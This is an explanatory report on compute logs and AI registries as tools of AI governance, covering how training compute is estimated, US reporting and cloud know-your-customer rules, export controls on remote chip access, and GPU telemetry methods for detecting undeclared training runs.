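# Compute logs and AI registries as tools of AI governance

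## What compute logs and AI registries record, and what accountability requires

Compute logs and AI registries are records meant to make the people who build and use artificial intelligence accountable for it. A compute log shows which computer chips someone used, for how long and for what kind of work. An AI registry is an official list of AI models or systems, with specified facts about each one, such as its owner, purpose and test results. Governments in China, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States already run some form of registry. Compute logs are mostly commercial records kept by companies that rent out chips, and their use in regulation is newer and less settled.

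The case for compute logs and AI registries starts with their use in detecting violations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that if a firm ignores a law requiring safety measures during the training of powerful models, the authorities can penalize it only if they find out. Whether they act once they know is a separate matter, and most of the difficulty lies there.

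### Chips, training runs and the cloud

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first designed to render images. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks well. Sastry and colleagues date the start of the current AI era to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs.

A neural network is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. The developer feeds in data, which for a language model means tokens, or short fragments of text. The chips compute a prediction, measure its error and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this cycle over trillions of tokens. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. One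 answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular product gives a great many answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development.

All this work is called compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A FLOP count measures the total work done, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

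Few developers own the chips they train on. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which act as cloud providers, renting out the chips in their data centres over the internet. So the firm that knows how many chips ran, and for how many hours, is often not the firm that knows what they were training.

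### Why compute is easier to track than data or algorithms

Building an AI model requires data, algorithms and compute, and a regulator could in principle monitor any of the three. Sastry and colleagues argue for monitoring compute because of four of its properties.

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place, with the power and cooling to run them. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user by closing the network connection. It is quantifiable because chips have published speeds and anyone with access can count them. Very few companies supply it. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing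 data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared.

Data and algorithms have almost none of this. A dataset or a published method can be copied for free, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But a chip can do only one customer's work at a time.

The argument is good, but it covers less than it first seems to. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most large data centres mix AI with other work. A trained model is a file, as easy to copy as any dataset, and one copy can run on a small number of chips. Monitoring compute is therefore a reasonable way to oversee the making of large models, but it works poorly for tracking where they go next. It also misses small, specialised models that may be dangerous despite using little compute in training, as Sastry and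 colleagues acknowledge.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Laws that single out the largest models identify them by training compute. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accepts either of the two standard methods for working out whether a model meets the threshold.

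The first works from the model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find the corrections costs about twice as much again, or four operations. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little under the EU threshold.

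*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives the same amount of compute.

A developer calculating training compute must count every pass over the same text. One model in the Commission's annex had only 61 billion tokens of data but was trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. An outsider who knows only such a model's total parameter count will overestimate its training compute, possibly by a lot.

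The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's account of its methods, *Estimation*, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP when it runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need about 32,000 such chips for the same 90 days, or the original 10,000 for more than nine months. The chip speed in this example is close to that of Nvidia's H100, which the Commission rates at 989 trillion FLOP per second. By January 2026 the H100 had dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue,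 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Faster chips reduce the number needed, so a chip count means little unless the record also gives the type of chip.

Llama can also be used to check this method. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 39.3 million H100 hours for the family's three models combined. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The first formula gives about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the three models, which implies a utilisation of around 32%, inside Epoch AI's range. An outsider with only the chip-hours would have had to guess the utilisation, and any estimate between 4.2 and 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP would have looked reasonable.

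### Who holds the numbers

Only the developer knows the parameter and token counts, and mostly only the developer knows the utilisation. The cloud provider also knows the number of chips and the hours they ran, because it needs them for billing. Only the chips' peak speed is public. A regulator who wants to check a developer's figure independently would therefore naturally go to the provider, but the resulting estimate will still lack the utilisation.

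Developers have become less willing to disclose their compute use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on 100 disclosure indicators. Nine cover compute, including the amount used in the final training run, the hardware, the duration and the provider. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the industry as systemically opaque about training compute. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six of the 13 companies scored, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, received zero for basic model information, which includes model size.

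Outsiders have to estimate the training compute that developers don't disclose, and their estimates can be very imprecise. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is probably right to within a factor of three, "likely" for a factor of ten and "speculative" for a factor of about thirty. Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, is speculative. A factor of thirty is larger than the difference between the EU and US thresholds, so an estimate that imprecise could not settle which rules apply.

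The European Commission asks providers of the largest models to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one do not count. Excluding the parent model's training could leave a very capable model with a low compute figure. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. The margin is sensible because compute can be hard to estimate before a run has finished, but it means a provider could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that crossed 10^25.

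A record that excludes experiments and covers only final training runs would miss most of a developer's work. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it finds the same pattern at other laboratories.

No government checks these figures independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own reports and have no technical means of verifying that the figures are correct or that developers have disclosed every run.

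### Four kinds of record

Proposals for "tracking AI" or "an AI registry" often run together records that have different authors and different readers.

| Record | What one entry describes | Who fills it in | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of chips | A chip or batch of chips, and its owner | Chip makers, sellers and buyers | Export-control officials, regulators |
| Log of chip activity | A customer's use of certain chips over a period | Cloud providers and data-centre operators | The provider's billing staff; regulators, where a law lets them |
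| Registry of models | A trained model and its developer | The developer | A regulator; sometimes the public |
| Registry of uses | A system at work in a particular organisation | The organisation that uses it, or its supplier | Citizens, journalists, auditors, legislators |

Suppose a city housing office uses a chatbot to sort applications. A list of chips would show who owns the hardware, for example Microsoft. The compute log would show that a Microsoft customer used it heavily on certain days. A registry of models would list the model behind the chatbot, its developer and perhaps its training compute. Only a registry of uses would name the housing office, so only that record would help an applicant who suspects that her application was rejected automatically.

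Nothing links these records automatically. An investigator could trace the applicant's complaint back to the model's training only if the housing office had named the exact model version and the developer had tied that version to a training run on an identifiable cloud account.

People most often confuse chip lists with activity logs. The best public information on chips today is unofficial, and Epoch AI warns that its *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not usage. Sastry and colleagues discuss an official international registry in which makers and resellers would report each transfer of a high-end chip. Even a perfect registry would not show how chips are used inside a cloud provider. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates these records as one of the few monitoring tools ready to use now. But each provider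 has records only for its own customers, and a company that trains on its own chips has no provider. Learning a customer's real name also requires a know-your-customer check, which banks have long had to make and some governments want cloud providers to make as well.

Designers of logs and registries have to decide who may read them as well as what they record. A log detailed enough to expose a secret training run could also reveal to rivals what a company is building, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of such reports would be an attractive target for spies. Compute logs therefore tend to be confidential, with a single official reader. Registries of AI uses tend to be published, because they contain fewer secrets and the uses affect many people. This difference greatly affects who can hold anyone to account.

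### What accountability requires

Accountability began as bookkeeping, according to Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to declare what they possessed, and royal agents assessed it and listed it in the Domesday Books. The king was calling his subjects to account, but Bovens notes that the direction has since reversed, so that authorities now answer to citizens. AI registries can serve either form of accountability. A registry of frontier models resembles the Domesday Books because a state records what powerful subjects hold, while a registry of the algorithms that a government uses is a way for the government to answer to its citizens.

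Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complains that "accountability" has become a general term of praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call that official to account. Records belong to the mechanism, which Bovens defines strictly. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens regards transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not guarantee that any specific forum will look at it.

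The account-giving has three stages: information, then questioning, then judgement with possible consequences. Four tests for a compute log or registry follow from them.

The information stage yields two tests. The first is coverage, meaning whether the model, chip or use is in the record at all. The second is accuracy, meaning whether the entry is true. A registry that listed every system with a self-flattering description of each would pass the first test and fail the second. The questioning stage yields the third test, use, meaning whether anyone consults the record and asks questions based on it. Timing matters here because a forum often wants an entry only after something has gone wrong. The US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended in *AI System Documentation* (2024) that developers and users keep their records for as long as a system is in development or in service and for some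 years afterward. The last stage yields the test of consequence, meaning whether anything happens to the actor as a result.

For the fourth test, Bovens requires only that sanctions be possible, not that anyone impose them. He prefers the word "consequences" because a fine is only one kind, along with a minister's resignation or bad publicity. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Audit offices usually cannot compel anyone, but a parliament that reads their reports can. So a registry that has never led to a fine may still have worked, by deterring people or by leading an agency to drop a bad system before entering it. But a claim of deterrence should have evidence to support it, such as a body with the power to act and some sign that it reads the entries.

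A registry can easily pass the first test, coverage, and fail the last, consequence. Coverage requires a form, a deadline and an official to chase late entries. For an entry to have consequences, there must also be a standard to judge it against, a body with the staff and authority to judge it, and a penalty or embarrassment that the actor would want to avoid. A legislature can create the form quickly and leave the rest for later. The entries may also be too vague to judge. If a department describes a system's purpose as "improving services", a court or a reporter could not show that the description is false.

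The transparency index, which is run outside government, shows the same gap. Its researchers score the disclosures of 13 major developers against set criteria, and people read the results. Yet the average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 41 in the 2025 edition. Part of the drop comes from tougher questions, but companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. A company that declines loses only some points. By contrast, Stanford HAI reports that Google's delay in publishing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, because Google had publicly committed to releasing those documents. Nobody fined Google, but the lawmakers had the standing to question it and a public commitment to judge it against.

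## US federal rules on reporting training runs and identifying cloud customers

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. In between, the Commerce Department ran one mandatory survey of developers and proposed two permanent reporting rules, but seems to have finalized neither rule. There is therefore a lot of evidence about how officials would design such records, but very little about how the records would have worked.

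### What the order required

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), put duties on developers, on owners of large computing clusters and on cloud providers.

Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. They had to describe current and planned training, say who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and explain how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, developers had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

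The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or held a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. That is about 100,000 H100s at the speed the European Commission uses, or half as many counting 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. A developer that reached 10^26 operations by running 32,000 H100s for 90 days would have to report the model but not the cluster.

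The order told Commerce to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their chips to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. The order listed the records a reseller must keep: the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to log in, with dates and times.

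### The two proposed rules

In January 2024, Commerce proposed the rule for cloud providers, which combined know-your-customer checks on cloud accounts with a duty to record foreign training runs. Executive Order 13984 had already called for the checks in January 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs US export controls, describes the recording duty as building on that order. According to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, US providers and their US resellers would each have had to run a customer identification programme, and the public had until 29 April 2024 to comment.

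The training reports covered less than the identity checks did. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, a model counted only if it met certain technical conditions and could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities or social engineering. The second condition is hard for a cloud provider to apply in its records, because it can count chip-hours but can't easily judge what a customer's half-trained model will be able to do.

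In September 2024 Commerce proposed a separate rule for developers and cluster owners, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A US company would have to email the department every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 days to fix any incomplete answer. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

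The table sets the minimum that the order laid down for cloud providers' reports beside the contents of the September proposal.

| Information | Cloud providers, about foreign customers | US developers and cluster owners |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The foreign person doing the training | The reporting company itself |
| Training runs | That a qualifying run exists | Runs above 10^26 operations, including those planned for the next six months |
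| Compute held | Not in the minimum | Clusters above 10^20 operations per second |
| Safety tests | Not in the minimum | Red-team results and the measures taken in response |
| Model weights | Not in the minimum | Who owns and holds them, and how they are protected |

The six-month plans were the most ambitious part, because officials would have learned about a model before anyone had trained it. Almost every other record of AI covers something that already exists. The quarterly timetable weakened this advantage, though. A notice due on 15 April would list plans up to 15 October. If a company decided in late April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, it would first report the run on 15 July. Commerce would then send its questions, and the answers might not arrive until mid-August, two weeks after the run had finished. The rule would have worked well for runs that companies planned long in advance.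 The very largest runs usually are, since companies have to secure the chips.

A bigger gap was that the two proposals together would not have given Commerce two independent accounts of any training run. Commerce would have received information on US developers' runs only from the developers themselves, and on foreign developers' runs only from their cloud providers.

### What remained after the order

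Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with a batch of other Biden orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The comment period on the September proposal had closed only the previous October.

There is little official record of either proposal after that. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal 2025, has nine entries for Commerce. Neither proposal is among them, and the only rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security concerns firearms licences. This doesn't prove that Commerce formally withdrew the proposals, but it is consistent with both having stalled. The developers' rule was meant to carry out Order 14110 and lost its purpose when that order was revoked. The customer-identity rule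 was also based on the 2021 order, so a later administration could in principle revive it without starting over.

Commerce did collect data once, through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that major developers and compute providers had answered by the September proposal. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that let Commerce demand the answers, also made them confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers were complete or true, or whether any official acted on them.

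Only the design can be judged, and it does better on some of the four tests than on others. On coverage, the Federal Register notice estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. A list that short is easy to keep complete, but only because it leaves out nearly all models. On accuracy, Commerce would have relied on what companies reported. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposal set up no routine inspections, only a check for missing answers.

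The scheme's strongest point was that Commerce had to follow each notice with questions, so at least one official would have read every filing, which is more than most registries can guarantee. Its weakness was that the order set no test result that would stop a company from training or releasing a model. The reasons Commerce gave for collecting the data were mostly about defence supply, meaning which models the armed forces could rely on and whether the government should invest in more of them. A company could have met its whole obligation by truthfully reporting an alarming red-team result. Officials might still have responded using other powers, but the scheme ended too early to show whether they would have.

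### Cloud providers as record keepers

While Commerce was drafting its rules, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud providers as a check on developers. Governments already use private firms this way. Airlines, for example, have to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Under the proposal, compute providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

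Providers need little new data for the record-keeping role, because they already have account details, payment details and chip-hours from billing, as well as technical readings such as power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably use this data to tell how much compute a job used and what kind of job it was, such as training or inference, without opening the customer's files.

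An H100 running at its full rated speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take at least 28 million chip-hours, or 14 million with 8-bit arithmetic. A provider can therefore use its bills alone to rule out every account below that level, which must be nearly all of them, and look more closely at the rest. It is harder to tell whether the remaining accounts are training a model or serving one, and that depends on the technical readings.

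The paper acknowledges, however, that a provider can't currently confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. So the provider could have checked the compute figures in a developer's report to Commerce, but not the more important red-team results.

A single provider also sees only part of what a customer does. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP with one provider for the first and longest stage of training. It then moves the model to another provider and uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, yet neither provider has a record of a run above 10^26. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several providers for ordinary commercial reasons. Splitting one stage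 across two companies' data centres is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. This is why the federal definitions of a cluster included a network speed.

A regulator could add up records from different providers only if it knew that the accounts belonged to the same customer. Large companies open accounts through subsidiaries and resellers, so identity checks have to trace ownership as well as names. The 2023 order applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the September proposal applied to any *training run* above that amount. The proposal defined training to include both early and late stages but didn't say whether a developer should add together the operations from each stage.

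In-house computing is the harder case because the developer keeps its own records. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to firms that train on their own chips, so that no firm escapes them by calling the work internal. This would close the gap in coverage, but the records would no longer be an independent check. Close partnerships raise a milder version of the problem, since a cloud company that has tied its business to one AI developer has good reasons not to report it and stronger reasons not to cut it off.

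### Cost, privacy and moving abroad

The burden of compliance is the weakest objection to developers' reports, but a fairly good objection to universal identity checks. Commerce estimated that the September rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, at firms whose training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The identity rules, however, had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to a foreign student renting one server as well as to a foreign laboratory renting 10,000 chips. The order let Commerce exempt providers, resellers or types of account that followed good security practice. Exemptions would have reduced the burden, but somebody would still have had to assess who qualified.

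The privacy objection is also strongest for small customers. Login addresses and times can show where a person was and when they worked, and a rule aimed at dangerous AI would have collected them from people who had never trained a model. Heim and colleagues avoid much of this by focusing on the few customers who use compute at the frontier. Their scheme would extend checks to domestic customers, whom the January proposal did not cover, but only above a high threshold. That seems better than checking all foreign customers but no American ones. However, limiting the record to a dozen firms would not protect their trade secrets. In its September notice, Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, and it had not settled the question when the order was revoked.

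If US providers report foreign training runs and others don't, foreign developers that value secrecy might rent elsewhere, and the US government would know less about their training runs than before. For this reason, Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. Customers have few alternatives in the short run because five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, but they can still find smaller providers abroad that run American chips. The US government has to regulate the chips themselves to reach those providers, and it began to do so in 2026.

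### Compute thresholds as legal triggers

The most debated objection was to the threshold itself. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposed using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Meanwhile, as training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute and stay below the threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and would go unreported, though it would be just as dangerous. Training compute also doesn't reflect abilities that a model gains by working longer on each answer, because that work counts as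 inference. The order's lower threshold for biology was presumably meant to cover small but dangerous models.

Defenders reply, with good reason, that a duty to report a run in advance needs a trigger that can be measured before the run starts. A developer can't test a model before training it, but it knows roughly how much compute it has booked. A threshold also spares small companies from working out whether the law applies to them. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies to question, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger. The September proposal mostly used it to decide which companies would have to answer questions.

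The 2023 order also told Commerce to update the threshold regularly. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the risk it is meant to address, which the order did not specify. According to the notice, future revisions were expected to limit how many more companies came under the rule, which suggests raising the threshold as computing grew. Raising it keeps paperwork down, and makes sense if only the most advanced models of the day are worrying, because those models will keep using more compute. If the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold ought to fall, because cheaper compute spreads that ability to more developers.

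### From reports to export licences

Since the order's repeal, federal policy on frontier models has relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up voluntary testing of new models. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the new order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Proposals for mandatory rules now focus more narrowly on Chinese companies that rent American chips they are not allowed to buy.

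The Commerce Department does not regard cloud computing as an export, because the customer uses a chip that stays where it is, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports, with licences and penalties. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that this would first require a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

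According to these law firms, the bill gives Commerce a power but does not itself impose a know-your-customer duty. Commerce would have to create that duty by regulation. It would probably need one, because a provider can't refuse a forbidden customer without knowing who the customer is.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion version in December 2025, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to pass the bill in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). By then two House members had introduced another bill, the Cloud Security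 Act, under which cloud providers could report suspected misuse to Commerce. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes that reporting as voluntary, so the bill would require less of providers than Commerce's January 2024 proposal.

Commerce then acted under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if an overseas data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Because the rule applies to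 chip exports, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, so the bill would still matter for those rentals.

The threshold is far lower than anything in the 2023 order. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, compared with tens of thousands for the order's cluster threshold. Data centres networked closely enough to work as one must add their totals together, but a customer could still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers.

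A data centre that ignores this rule risks losing access to American chips, a penalty that the earlier reports lacked. But the rule requires much less information. A data centre has to know who its customers are and how much computing power they get, but Commerce learns nothing about safety tests or planned models, and American developers don't have to report their training runs. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

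## Logging GPU activity to tell whether a chip is training a model

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023) proposed a way to check developers' reports of training runs against evidence from the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The proposal would require new features on every large-scale AI chip. Researchers have since tried simpler methods, mostly based on how much power a chip draws. By late 2026 they could often recognise training in the laboratory, but they had much less evidence from working data centres.

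### Snapshots, training records and inspections

Under Shavit's scheme, built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough to show how the run had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their snapshots and ask the developer to match each one to a recorded run. A snapshot without a matching record would be evidence of an undeclared run.

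The hard part for the inspector is confirming that the recorded data and settings lead to the saved weights. Shavit treats this as a new version of the proof-of-learning problem. The usual approach is to repeat parts of the training and compare the results, ideally without exposing the developer's data or methods.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a share *f* of all chips served an undeclared run, and inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each check misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*:

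chance of finding at least one chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the run used 1% of the chips (*f*) and inspectors make 300 checks (*n*), the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding the run. The total number of chips hardly matters. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000, as long as the run used 1% of them. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a run takes about 3/*f* checks.

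The share could be very small, though. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. Those chips would be 1% of a stock of one million, but only about 0.07% of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. Inspectors would then need about 4,500 checks, which still seems manageable at about 12 a day over a year.

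The formula assumes that every relevant chip is on the list and that each one holds usable evidence. If half the chips in the run had no readable snapshot, 300 checks would find the run only 78% of the time. No number of checks would find chips that were missing from the list, so the scheme also depends on knowing where chips are. Shavit deliberately left out consumer devices, so the scheme would not cover small runs on ordinary computers.

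Equipping chips for this kind of monitoring would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that a related technology, on-chip meters that count operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. The more recent experiments therefore start with signals that today's chips already give off.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training and inference both run data forward through the network, but training also works backward to correct the parameters. Because of this extra work, training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) call this a fundamental constraint, because a developer can't train a model without the extra work.

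A monitor can't use that ratio directly because it measures watts but not how much text the chip has processed. A busy chip may draw a lot of power during either training or inference. The pattern of power draw over time is more useful. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that training was easiest to recognise by the moment when the chip updates the parameters. This step, which inference lacks, mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and involves relatively little calculation, so the power draw dips briefly at every update.

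Large training runs also produce a regular pattern in power use. The chips all calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange corrections. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by around 30%. Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together, the pattern should be visible in the power supply of a whole building. Inference requests arrive at irregular times, so a data centre that is answering users' questions usually shows no such pattern.

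### Reading the chip's own sensors

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine readings built into Nvidia's GPUs, taken once a second, were enough to identify training. The readings were power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, the clock speed of each, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. None of them reveals the model or its training data. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

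The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers used the recordings of GPU activity to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a recording using yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average power is above a certain level.

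The forest correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches from runs it had not been trained on. It identified 98.9% of the stretches that came from AI training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same on five-second stretches. The researchers also left each GPU model out of the forest's training data in turn and tested the forest on that model, and accuracy was above 99% every time. This is encouraging because data centres keep buying new chips. But a forest built on recordings from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from a good range of hardware.

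Rahman and Tajdari and Gargiulo and Kulp both found that accuracy falls, sometimes steeply, when an operator deliberately disguises the work.

### Why most alarms could be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of the alarms were correct. But more than half of the test material was training, and a regulator looking for undeclared runs would face a very different proportion, so the 97% figure may not apply.

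Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 jobs whose owners say they are not training models, but 100 of those jobs are. The classifier catches about 99 of the 100. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900 jobs, which adds about 303 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are correct. If just ten of the 10,000 jobs were undeclared training, about 3% of the alarms would be correct, even though the classifier's error rates were the same.

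In general, if a share *p* of jobs is undeclared training, *r* is the recall and *q* is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *q*(1 − *p*))

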